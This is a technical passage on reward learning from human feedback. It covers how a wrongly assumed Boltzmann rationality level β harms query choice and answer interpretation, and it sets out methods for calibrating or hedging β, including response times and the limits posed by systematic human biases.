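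The same problem exists wherever people use a model to plan experiments. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out that the experimenter relies on the model both to design the experiment and to draw conclusions from it. They therefore consider separately whether each method is robust in design and in inference.

The damage from a wrong β depends on whether the learner uses it to choose queries or to update on the answers. If the learner chooses a query with the wrong β but updates with the right one, its conclusions are still valid, as *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains, because the probability of an answer under a given reward function doesn't depend on why the learner asked the question. A badly chosen query wastes the person's time, but on average its answer can't lead the learner away from the truth.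 This is no longer guaranteed if the update uses the wrong β.

Choosing a question and interpreting the answer are separate calculations, so an experimenter can give them different values of β. This makes four learners: one with the right β in both steps, one with the wrong β only when choosing, one with the wrong β only when interpreting, and one with the wrong β in both.

### Four learners in the coloured grid

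In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues compared these four learners in their coloured grid, with demonstrations, comparisons and stops all available. They used three settings:

| True β for demonstrations / comparisons / stops | Assumed β | Where the right β helped most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 / 10 / 1 | 1 | Choosing the query |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answer |
| Not stated, but highest for comparisons | Higher than all three | Both steps |

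In the top row, β differs a hundredfold between demonstrations and comparisons, but the default sets both to 1. If one arrow key is better than the other three by 1, a person with β = 0.1 presses it 27% of the time, barely more than chance, while the learner predicts 48%. The learner therefore overestimates the value of demonstrations and underestimates that of comparisons. In the paper's opening illustration, the learner with the default β relies on poor demonstrations, while the one with fitted values requests comparisons.

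Correcting only the choice of query moves the learner to comparisons, where the default underestimates a very reliable person and so does little harm.

In the middle row, the learner mostly asks the right question despite the wrong β. Demonstrations are this person's most reliable feedback, and a learner that assumes β = 10 for every type of feedback still requests them. But it then updates too strongly on them. A person with β = 1 presses the wrong key about half the time when the right one is better by 1. A learner that assumes β = 10 gives each wrong key a probability of 1 in 22,000, so it treats ordinary slips as overwhelming evidence against the true reward function.

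The bottom row combines the two problems. The learner asks for comparisons only if it uses the right β when choosing. But the assumed β is too high for comparisons as well, so asking for them doesn't keep the learner from misinterpreting the answers.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Ghosal and colleagues report the four learners' regret only in graphs, and the simulated people follow the Boltzmann model exactly. The settings also differ in several ways at once, including the true values, their order across feedback types and the assumed value. The example of the cook and the guest is small enough to isolate the effect of each error.

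### The cook's four options

The cook's expected information gain is no longer the right measure, because it describes what he expects to learn under his own assumptions. What he actually learns depends on the true β too. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose the expected generalized information gain (EGIG) for such cases. Applied to β, it is

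EGIG(x) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(y | x, θ, true β) · log₂ [P(y | x, θ, assumed β) / P(y | x, assumed β)]

with the outer sum over reward functions θ and the inner sum over answers y. The answers come from the person as they are, while the logarithm comes from the learner's update. The result is the average change in the log-probability of the true reward function. If the two values of β agree, it equals the ordinary expected information gain, which is never negative. If they differ it can be negative, which means that the learner would have been better off, by this measure, without the answer.

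With the same menu and tastes as before, the cook's best query at β = 2 is to let the guest order from the menu. At β = 0.25, it is to offer a choice between the very hot dish and the completely bland one. The four combinations give these results, in bits:

| Where the cook uses the wrong β | True β = 2, assumed 0.25 | True β = 0.25, assumed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither step | 1.03 | 0.080 |
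| Only choosing the query | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Only interpreting the answer | 0.34 | −1.05 |
| Both steps | 0.27 | −0.86 |

The cook who underestimates a reliable guest still makes progress in every row, but when he makes both errors he gets only about a quarter of the available information. Part of this loss comes from offering a comparison when an order would have been twice as informative, and interpreting the answer correctly can't recover that part. Advice to assume a low β when unsure is therefore better suited to interpreting answers than to choosing questions.

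When the cook overestimates a noisy guest's rationality, the guest's answer can leave the cook with a worse estimate than no answer would. Half the guests care about sweetness, and their choice between hot and bland doesn't change the cook's estimate of their taste. Among the guests who care about spice, 73% pick the dish they prefer, and the probability the cook gives to their true taste doubles from 25% to 50%. The other 27% pick the wrong dish, and that probability falls from 25% to 0.017%. On a logarithmic scale, these drops far outweigh the doublings, which is why the average change is −1.05 bits.

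The wrong β looks less harmful when measured by the plain average of the probability that the cook gives to the true taste, which rises from 25% to 31%. As in the previous section, the wrong β also doesn't change his best guess after a single answer.

If the overestimating cook corrects only his choice of question, he does slightly worse, going from −0.86 to −1.05 bits. The better question for a noisy guest is also the one where he misinterprets the guest's mistaken answers most badly, so in this case he should correct his interpretation first.

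### How large an error is too large

For a noisy person, a simple approximation shows how much error in the interpretation an answer can tolerate. Let β be the true value and b the assumed one, and suppose that both are small compared with the inverse of the reward gaps. The loss from a wrong interpretation then grows with the square of the error, and the gain is

EGIG ≈ c · (β² − (β − b)²) = c · (2βb − b²)

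where c depends on the query. Dividing by cβ² gives the value of the answer relative to a correct interpretation:

| Assumed β divided by true β | Relative value of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | −80 |

Assuming half the true β loses roughly a quarter of the information, while assuming twice the true β loses roughly all of it. For the noisy guest's choice between hot and bland, all the information is lost at an assumed β of 0.54, a little over twice the true 0.25.

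The assumed β can be much further off when the person is reliable. For a guest with β = 2, the same comparison stays useful on average until the cook assumes a β of about 500, because this guest picks the wrong dish only about three times in 10,000.

In the cook's example, the average gain from an answer is zero at an assumed β of 0, rises to a peak at the true β and then falls, so an underestimate above zero never makes an answer worse than none. An underestimate can make an answer worse than none in other cases, as in the example of the red and blue tiles in the previous section.

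### What a single default hides

To choose between feedback types, the learner needs to know how reliable the person is at each. When the rationality levels β are small, each type's information gain grows with the square of its own β. Multiplying every β by the same factor then leaves the ranking of types unchanged, so the ranking depends on the βs only through their ratios.

When the guest's β values for orders and comparisons are equal and small, the comparison has an advantage of 2.3 to 1. To overcome it, the β for orders must be more than 1.5 times (the square root of 2.3) the β for comparisons. A cook who uses one default for both assumes this ratio is 1, so he cannot detect a difference between the guest's two values, whichever default he picks.

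At higher values of β, the level matters as well as the ratio, so the best query changed in the four-way table even though each guest had the same β for both feedback types.

With separate values for orders and comparisons, the cook's example reproduces the pattern of all three settings in the coloured grid. The values are different, but the relations between them are similar. The results are again in bits:

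| Where the cook uses the wrong β | Orders 0.25, comparisons 10, assumed 2 | Orders 1, comparisons 0.5, assumed 10 | Orders 0.25, comparisons 1, assumed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither step | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Only choosing the query | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Only interpreting the answer | 0.96 | −3.98 | 0.29 |
| Both steps | −0.86 | −3.98 | −0.86 |

For the guest in the left column, the result depends almost entirely on asking for a comparison. In the middle column, the right and the wrong β both lead to asking for an order, so only the interpretation of the answer affects the result. In the right column, choosing the wrong question and misinterpreting the answer each do substantial harm. The calculation shows that these mechanisms are enough to produce the pattern in the grid, though it can't prove that they operated there.

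A single default β also distorts how the cook combines answers. Suppose a guest orders the very hot dish, then prefers the completely bland dish when comparing the two. If the cook uses the same β for both answers, whatever its value, they cancel exactly, leaving a taste for hot food and a taste for bland food equally probable. If the guest actually has β = 0.25 for orders and β = 2 for comparisons, the odds should be about 1,100 to 1 in favour of a taste for bland food.

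Two recent methods allow more than one β even within a feedback type. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one β for a person's initial demonstrations and another for the additional ones the robot requests, on the ground that people attend to different things in each. Each β is a list with one number per task feature. The researchers tune these numbers on held-out simulated feedback.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot sets such a list before every comparison, based on which features it assumes the person will attend to. A zero removes a feature from the likelihood. This is more flexible than a default, but if the person does attend to a feature that the robot set to zero, the robot would still make the same two errors, scoring the query wrongly and then attributing the answer to the other features.

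### Signs of a wrong β in a running system

Outside a simulation, nobody can look up the true β to see which step has gone wrong. The calculations above suggest several warning signs, but these are inferred from how the errors work and have not been tested.

One sign of a wrong rationality level is that the learner always requests the same feedback type, whatever answers it receives. A default that overrates demonstrations could cause this, as in the left column of the last table. But always requesting one type may also be correct, since comparisons are the best query from the start for a guest with β = 0.25. To check, the designer can vary the assumed β of one feedback type at a time and score the queries again. If small changes alter which query scores highest, the choice depends on a β value that nobody has measured.

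The learner may also keep asking nearly identical questions. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* warns that a wrong model can cause this in adaptive learning. In its example, the learner fits a straight line to data, and the information gain is always highest at the two ends of the range, so it never measures the middle, where it would discover that the relationship is curved.

If the learner interprets answers with the wrong β, its confidence should rise while its predictions of new answers stay poor. The designer can test for this by checking whether the learner's predicted probabilities match how often it is correct on comparisons it has not used. Accuracy alone is a poor standard because a noisy person's mistakes are unpredictable even to someone who knows the reward perfectly. At β = 0.25, someone who knew the tastes of the spice-loving and spice-hating guests exactly would still predict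 only 73% of their choices between hot and bland. If the learner assigns 99% probability to predictions that are correct 73% of the time, it is probably overestimating β, whereas if it assigns them 60%, an underestimate is more likely. A wrong reward model could also produce either mismatch.

The test comparisons should also vary in difficulty. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) sorts its comparisons into four groups by the size of the reward gap and weights each group equally, so that easy pairs don't dominate the result. The sorting is exact because the simulated people's reward functions are known. With real people, the designer would have to sort by the learned gap, which may be wrong.

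Sometimes the frequency of the answers gives evidence about β even before anyone knows the reward. A cook who assumes β = 2 expects 54% of first orders to be for one of the four extreme dishes, but guests with β = 0.25 order one only 21% of the time. A few dozen guests would be enough to see the difference.

The first answer to the choice between hot and bland can't give such a warning, because the learner assigns each dish a probability of 50% at any β. To detect a wrong β, a learner that asks only evenly balanced questions must repeat some of them or wait for later answers to contradict earlier ones. Catanach and Das's second score, expected discriminatory information, measures how well an experiment would distinguish the assumed model from an alternative. A learner could occasionally use this score to choose a query that tests its β, rather than one meant to learn about the reward.

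It also helps to run a second learner that asks random questions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that under a wrong model, information gain can favour experiments that only appear highly informative. If the selected questions don't improve predictions more than random ones do, the scores probably rest on a wrong assumption, though not necessarily a wrong β.

Simulations give examples of other causes. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), a Bayesian active learner did best when the noise was in the person's responses. When the person's preferences themselves varied from answer to answer, active learning beat random questions only if the variation was small. Park and Collins found that a learner using information gain needed 563 comparisons to predict 90% of held-out preferences correctly, against 958 for random questions.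 But with the largest number of outcomes they tested, it needed more comparisons than random questioning. They suggest that it asked about regions where it had little data and its candidate reward functions simply extrapolated differently.

### Hedging when β is unknown

A cook who can't tell whether a guest has β = 0.25 or β = 2 doesn't have to bet on one value. If he considers both equally likely, he can average the two probabilities of each answer and use the average in both steps. An order then has an expected gain of 0.39 bits, compared with 0.28 for the best comparison, so he asks for an order. His results depend on how he interprets it:

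| Interpretation of the order | Guest has β = 0.25 | Guest has β = 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume β = 2 | −0.86 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Assume β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Average over both | −0.11 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

The low β is the safest of the three interpretations, but averaging yields twice as much information overall. Averaging keeps most of the gain from reliable guests but causes a small average loss with noisy ones.

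Park and Collins treat β similarly. Their learner keeps a joint posterior over β and the reward function, and draws samples of both to score queries and predict answers. It handles only comparisons, so it doesn't have to choose between feedback types. They test it only in simulation, and the main experiments vary the rule for choosing queries but not the treatment of β, so they don't show how much that treatment contributes.

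Another option is to allow for occasional random answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Each answer to a comparison then has a probability of at least 5%, which limits the damage from any single mistake. For the cook who assumes β = 2 and offers a noisy guest the hot and the bland dish, this raises the average gain from −1.05 to −0.11 bits. With a reliable guest, it lowers the average gain only from 0.50 to 0.46 bits.

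Barlas and colleagues make both steps robust by using a loss function that gives suspicious data less weight, instead of the likelihood, to score experiments and to update. In one test, the learner had to locate two objects by choosing where to measure the strength of their signals. When some measurements were corrupted, the standard method failed to find both objects, while theirs explored more widely and found them. Across their experiments, their method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. However, the weights depend on how far a numerical measurement lies from its expected value. A choice between two trajectories has no such distance, so the method would need a different loss function to handle comparisons.

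## Measuring a person's rationality level

A learner that averages over several values of β loses some of the information in a reliable person's answers. To recover it, the learner has to measure β. The simplest way is to ask the person about a reward function that they both already know.

### Calibration with a known reward function

Ghosal and colleagues used this procedure in 2022:

1. Choose a reward function and tell the person what it is, for example that red tiles earn 3 points and blue tiles cost 2.
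2. Ask for demonstrations, comparisons and stops that serve this reward function.
3. Repeat with a few other reward functions.
4. For each feedback type separately, find the β that makes the person's answers most probable.
5. Use these fitted values on the real task, where the learner doesn't know the reward function.

Because the learner knows the reward of every option in step 4, β is the only unknown:

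fitted β = the β that maximises Σ [β · r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β · r(c))], with the outer sum over answers and the inner sum over the options c in each query

At the best-fitting β, the model's expected reward equals the reward the person actually obtained. This is the average-reward constraint from which Jeon and colleagues derived the Boltzmann formula, so the fit depends only on the total reward the person's choices earned. Demonstrations take more computing because the soft Q-values change with β, so the learner has to plan again for every β it tries.

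Suppose a person answers 20 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 15 right. The model matches this 75% success rate when exp(β) = 15/5, so the fitted β is ln 3, or about 1.1. The standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.52, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1.

That interval is wide for a number with such large effects. For a noisy person, assuming twice the true β can remove all the value of an answer. A person with β = 0.5 has a 17% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 comparisons right, and the fitted β is then more than twice the true value.

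A demonstration contains many choices, so the learner gets more information about β from it. Five demonstrations of 25 steps contain 125 key presses. If one arrow key is better than the other three by 1 at every step, a person who presses the best key 60 times has a fitted β of 1.02, with a standard error of only 0.18. This assumes each press is a separate decision, which is doubtful for someone steering quickly.

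### Too few mistakes, or too many

If the person gets all 20 comparisons right, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the fitted value is infinite. This happens 8% of the time for a person with β = 2 and 38% of the time for one with β = 3. If the learner used an infinite β, the person's next mistake would permanently rule out the true reward function.

A perfect run sets a lower limit on β, because someone with a β below 1.8 would get every answer right less than 5% of the time. A common correction adds half an answer to both the right and wrong counts. For a perfect run of 20 answers, this gives a β of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. With 15 right answers, it only lowers the estimate from 1.10 to 1.04.

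Very noisy people cause the opposite problem. About half the time, a person with β = 0.1 gets ten or fewer of the 20 comparisons right, and the fitted β is then zero or negative. A learner that sets β to zero calculates that comparisons provide no information, so it never requests another one and can't correct the estimate.

Better-chosen calibration questions help with both problems. Comparisons that are too easy or too close reveal little about β, because almost everyone gets the easy ones right and guesses on the close ones. The most informative reward gap is about 2.4/β, at which the person is right 92% of the time. Even then, the standard error of β after n comparisons is about 1.5 · β/√n, or a third of β after 20. Since nobody knows β in advance, the designer should use a range of gaps.

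If the estimate is still uncertain, a value from the lower part of the interval is better. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, in gridworlds. With few demonstrations, its method did best when the assumed β was somewhat below the true one, but with more data, assuming too low a β reduced the learner's performance more noticeably.

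### How accurate the fit was in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues used five queries for each of four random calibration reward functions, so every fit was based on 20 answers. They report mean errors in β of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops.

The average error of 0.06 for comparisons is surprisingly low. With 20 ideally chosen comparisons and β = 1, the absolute error should average about 0.27. The lower figure is plausible if the simulated people had a β of around 0.2, or if it is a squared error, but the paper doesn't specify the β values or the type of error. The regret results are better evidence that the fit was good enough, since the learner with the fitted β did almost as well as the one with the true β.

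These experiments also don't account for the answers used in calibration. The calibrated learner used 20 answers to measure β for one feedback type, then only five to learn the reward function. The default learner got only the same five. If the person's time is scarce, it would be fairer to give the default learner 20 more answers about the real task. Calibration makes more sense if the same person will teach many reward functions and the fitted β carries over from one to the next.

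### A user study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58, in sessions of about 45 minutes. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in the coloured grid. The screen always showed how many points each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned 250 points.

The demonstrations were hard to give. Participants steered a circle with the arrow keys while the interface ran at six steps per second, so all 25 steps took about four seconds. If they pressed nothing, the circle kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, saw both paths and could read how many steps each path spent on each colour, so they could find the better path by multiplying and adding.

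For each participant, the researchers fitted β on the data from four reward functions, then had the learner infer the fifth. They repeated this with each reward function held out in turn, which gave 35 trials. Two-tailed paired t-tests compared the results with those of a learner that assumed β = 1:

| What the learner used | p-value for fitted against default β |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
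| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | 0.0001 |

The fitted β improved results for demonstrations and especially for active selection. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost without mistakes. The simulations had predicted this pattern.

However, the p-values are too small because the t-tests treat the 35 trials as independent. Each person contributed five trials, and any two fits for the same person share most of their data. If the benefit of fitting has a correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same person, the 35 trials carry as much information as about 12 independent ones. With only seven people, the p-values then become roughly 0.21 for demonstrations and 0.04 for active selection. The true correlation could be lower or higher. The result for active selection is fairly robust to this problem, but the result for demonstrations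 may not be.

The study's design also made a large difference between feedback types almost certain. In demonstrations, one late key press could produce several wrong steps in a row, so the fitted β for demonstrations partly measures reaction speed. All participants gave their 25 demonstrations before their 25 comparisons, so they had already practised with the reward functions when they started the comparisons, which were the easier task. The results support fitting β when one feedback type is much harder than another, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

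Participants had already answered ten queries for each reward function in a fixed order, so the active learner must have chosen from those. A learner with thousands of possible queries could gain more from a good β, or lose more from a bad one.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from measuring each person. A learner that assumed the same lower β for everyone's demonstrations might have done nearly as well. The study compared the fitted values only with a default of 1, not with a value fitted to the other participants.

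The most basic limitation is that participants were given a reward function instead of using their own. Ghosal and colleagues call this having to "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They point to an earlier study in which a similar calibration worked with people in a driving simulator, but expect it to be harder elsewhere. People who must look up what green tiles are worth may make mistakes they wouldn't make about their own wishes. But people are often unsure what they want, and a table of points removes that uncertainty. The fitted β could therefore be too low or too high for the real task.

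### Fitting β when the reward is unknown

The alternative is to estimate β from answers about the person's own reward function. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the candidate reward functions. For each β, the learner computes the probability of all the answers under each candidate, weights these probabilities by the prior, and adds them up. It then picks the β with the highest total.

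β is difficult to measure because a person's choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. Statistical work on language models usually removes this ambiguity by convention. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so researchers have to impose a normalisation or rely on the ranking alone.

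Fixing the reward scale helps only if the questions are varied enough. The person from an earlier example, who values red tiles at 0.8 and blue tiles at 0.6 and has β = 2, prefers red to blue 59.9% of the time. A person with β = 0.4 who values red at 1 and blue at 0 would do the same. Both reward functions have length 1, so the learner can't tell the two people apart from this comparison alone. If the learner also asks the first person to compare each colour with a tile worth nothing, they prefer red 83.2% of the time and blue 76.9% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 1.6 and 1.2. Each log-odds is β times the colour's value. The squares of the two values must add up to 1, so β is √(1.6² + 1.2²), or 2.

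With few answers, the joint fit tends to overestimate β, because the learner can adjust the reward function until mistakes look like preferences. Suppose a person answers at random and the learner fits four colour values. If the tile counts of the trajectories vary freely, some reward function fits all the answers perfectly in 94% of cases after five comparisons, 25% after ten and 0.2% after 20. When a perfect fit exists, the most probable combination of reward function and β has an infinite β.

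Averaging over reward functions protects against this error. At infinite β, the probability of five answers is the share of candidate reward functions that agree with all of them, which averages 1 in 30 for the patterns that can be fitted. At β = 0, the probability is 1 in 32. Because the two probabilities are so close, the learner correctly treats five answers as almost no evidence about β.

### Reference points for β

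Researchers have also made β identifiable by adding a reference point. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let β vary with a person's characteristics, such as expertise. Their formula for β has a fixed part and a part that the learner estimates. For example, β could be 1 for novices and 1 + γ for experts, where the learner estimates γ. If novices choose the better of two answers 73.1% of the time and experts 88.1%, the reward gap is 1 and γ is 1. Without the fixed part, the learner could double everyone's β, halve all the rewards, and fit the data equally well.

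They alternate between estimating the rewards with γ fixed and estimating γ with the rewards fixed. Each of these problems has a single local minimum, so gradient descent works well, but the joint problem may have several. Their convergence proof therefore requires a starting point close enough to the true values.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate how people value risky prospects. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) fits a utility function and the scale of a person's errors together by maximum likelihood. It also uses prior knowledge of the person's attitude to risk to narrow the range of utility functions that could explain the same choices.

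Repeating a question gives a simpler reference point. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a learner that can consult several teachers who share a reward function but differ in β. To estimate each β, they look at how often a teacher picks the worse of two fixed items. If this probability is P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (reward gap between the two items)

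Suppose one teacher picks the worse item 25% of the time and another 10% of the time. The formula gives 1.1 and 2.2 for β times the gap. The gap is unknown, but it is the same for both teachers, so the second teacher's β is twice the first's. If the gap later turns out to be 2, the β values are 0.55 and 1.1.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method with two simulated teachers, with β values of 0.01 and 1. The learner acted at random for 1,000 steps, then estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger one was 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.25, although they call this accurate. The method can distinguish a nearly random teacher from a fairly reliable one, but not a β of 0.01 from one of 0.2.

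Their other example shows how easily the scale can go wrong. They treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as teachers and calculate β from how often each test detects an infection, which gives 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for PCR tests. If the utilities for a healthy and an infected patient differ by 1, these values imply believable success rates of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the example's utilities range from 0.5 to 8, and with a difference of 7.5, the antigen test would err about once in 20,000 cases.

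Someone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes the estimate of P too extreme and the estimate of β too high. Spreading the repetitions over a long session, or hiding them among other questions, would reduce this effect.

The learner can avoid repetition if several trainers judge overlapping sets of items. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates the items' values and the trainers' rationality together. If the trainers value the items the same way, the learner can infer the ratios between their β values from their choices, without calibration data.

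The same reasoning should apply to one person who gives several types of feedback. The learner can use comparisons to estimate the reward function multiplied by β for comparisons, and demonstrations to estimate the same function multiplied by β for demonstrations. Dividing one by the other leaves the ratio of the two β values. For noisy people, this ratio is what the learner needs to choose between feedback types, so a designer could correct that choice without inventing a calibration reward. The learner would still need the absolute β values to interpret the answers, and enough answers of each type to estimate the ratio.

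### Response times

A person who hesitates before choosing probably sees little difference between the options. Most work on this uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v, with random fluctuations on the way. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at distance a on either side. With fluctuations of a standard size,

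P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)) and average time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with 2av in place of β times the reward gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes this connection and uses response times as additional evidence about the reward.

Suppose two people both pick the better option 73% of the time, but the first takes 0.23 time units on average and the second takes 0.92. We can't distinguish them by their choices alone, but we can tell from their response times that the second person has weaker evidence (v = 0.5, compared with 1 for the first) and waits for more of it before choosing (a = 1, compared with 0.5).

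Response times remain informative even when a person almost always picks the better option. With a = 0.5, the person picks it 99.3% of the time at v = 5 and 99.995% of the time at v = 10. Twenty comparisons would almost never reveal that difference, but the average response time at v = 10 is half as long. Response times could therefore help measure rationality when a person answers all 20 comparisons correctly.

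According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a model can't adapt to every new kind of person from binary choices alone, but it can if response times are added. This works because, with choices counted as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, which is proportional to the reward gap when a is fixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to groups in which each labeller has their own v, and estimates the group's average. For linear reward models, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives an estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n answers. It also notes that many existing experiments recorded time stamps, even if nobody planned to analyse them.

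Response times separate v from a, but v combines the reward gap with the person's sensitivity to it, so a small gap can produce the same v as a large one if the person is more sensitive to it. The 2026 paper on in-context adaptation resolves this by setting v equal to the reward gap and a to ½ for everyone, which amounts to fixing β at 1. To measure β from response times, the learner still needs a known gap or a shared scale.

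Real response times also include time spent reading, watching clips and being distracted. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, but discusses these complications. If the first person in the example needs one extra time unit to read each question, and the learner doesn't subtract it, the estimated v falls from 1 to 0.19. For trajectories of different lengths, viewing time would vary between comparisons, so subtracting a constant would not be enough.

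### Updating β during a session

A learner can also keep updating its estimate of β while it works, by mixing a few questions with known answers into the real ones. Suppose it starts with β = 0.25 and β = 2 equally likely and asks comparisons with a gap of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the odds for β = 2 by 1.6, and each mistake divides them by 3.7, so one mistake cancels out nearly three correct answers. If the learner also gives recent answers more weight, it can detect when the person gets tired.

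*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead sets β for each comparison from its content. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner then uses

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which β drops to one half and k sets how sharply it drops. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The learner can therefore lower the weight of a single suspicious answer without waiting for a pattern of mistakes.

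The method still needs known answers. The researchers choose k and θ by how well the method separates correct from biased choices in a validation set, and use 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the language model's judgments. The resulting β never exceeds 1, so it measures how much to trust one answer relative to another, not how reliable the person is on the reward function's own scale.

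## When no rationality level describes the person

A fitted β measures how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, but not the direction of the errors. If the person keeps erring in the same direction, there may be no value of β that describes them.

### Noise and systematic error

Under the Boltzmann model with any β above zero, the best option is always the most likely choice, so mistakes average out over repeated answers. Suppose a noisy person picks the better of two trajectories 60% of the time. If we ask 101 times and the answers are independent, the majority is right in about 98% of cases. But if a bias makes someone pick the worse trajectory 60% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 98% of cases, and more answers only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

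Changing β doesn't help here, because it only stretches or shrinks the reward gap the learner infers and never reverses its sign. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* demonstrates this with language models, using training data in which three of every four labels favoured an answer that reflects a cognitive bias. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly in 42% of cases before training, but in about 2% after training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Using a separate β for each comparison raised this to 68%, but only because a second language model had judged which labels looked biased. For the kinds of bias the second model could barely detect, the gain was at most one percentage point.

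The Boltzmann model also assumes that people err only when they choose. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. Many biases distort that estimate. For example, suppose the near branch of a fork gives 1 point at once and the far branch gives 3 points after two steps. A short-sighted person who halves a reward's value for each step of waiting values the far branch at 0.75. If they choose by these distorted values with β = 1, they take the near branch 56% of the time. With the true values, every positive β predicts that they take it less than 50% of the time.

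A far-sighted person for whom the far branch really is worth 0.75 would behave the same way, so the learner can't distinguish the two at this fork. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) calls it a fundamental question whether a person's bias can be identified from behaviour at all. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer from one dataset both the reward and how the person decides.

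Some sets of answers fit no reward function. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses where b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. The direct comparisons favour one pair of responses over the other pair on average, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the favoured pair the lower average reward.

### Short-sighted, peak-focused and optimistic people

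In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested how much of a bias a fitted β can absorb. They simulated three kinds of people by changing how a person computes the value of a state:

- Short-sighted people discount later rewards too heavily.
- Peak-focused people care about the most intense moment of a trajectory rather than the sum of its rewards. A parameter α sets how far ahead they look for this peak.
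- Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes. They multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescale. A negative τ gives a pessimist.

All these people had β = 1 for their distorted values. One learner assumed β = 1 for the true values, another used a fitted β, and a third was given the exact bias.

With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for short-sighted and peak-focused people, though regret often stayed above that of the learner that knew the bias. Fitting β made no difference for optimists, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero in either direction. In a simulated driving task, fitting β again helped with short-sighted and peak-focused people.

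Ghosal and colleagues also combined short-sightedness with a focus on peaks. Regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default β, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted β and 0.05 (0.10) with the true bias model. Fitting a single number closed about four fifths of the gap in regret between the default β and the true model. The standard errors are too large to tell whether the fitted β was really worse than the true model.

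A lower β can stand in for short-sightedness. Suppose all rewards arrive after two steps and the person again halves them for each step. Every gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, so someone with β = 1 behaves exactly like a far-sighted person with β = 0.25. The substitution fails only when rewards arrive at different times, as at the fork.

Optimism is harder to capture with a single rationality level β because the distortion depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a safe route pays 1 and a risky route has a 10% chance of paying 5 and otherwise pays nothing. An optimist with τ = 1 believes the chance of winning is 94% and takes the risky route 98% of the time, although it is worth only 0.5 on average. If the prize is 1.5 instead, the same person takes the safe route 62% of the time, which matches a β of 0.59. A β fitted to the small prize is therefore useless for predicting choices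 when the prize is large.

### Why fitting fails

To find out when fitting β works, Ghosal and colleagues removed sampling error by calculating what the learner would conclude from unlimited demonstrations. They then measured how much the fitted β varied across reward functions and how closely the Boltzmann model could match the biased behaviour under each candidate reward function.

For short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable across reward functions. It varied more for optimists, and no candidate β matched the behaviour well under extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40). When people discounted almost everything beyond the next step (a discount factor of 0.1), β was stable and matched their behaviour closely, but the learner that used it still did worse than the one that knew the bias. For peak-focused people, β was most stable at settings where the learner that used it also did worse.

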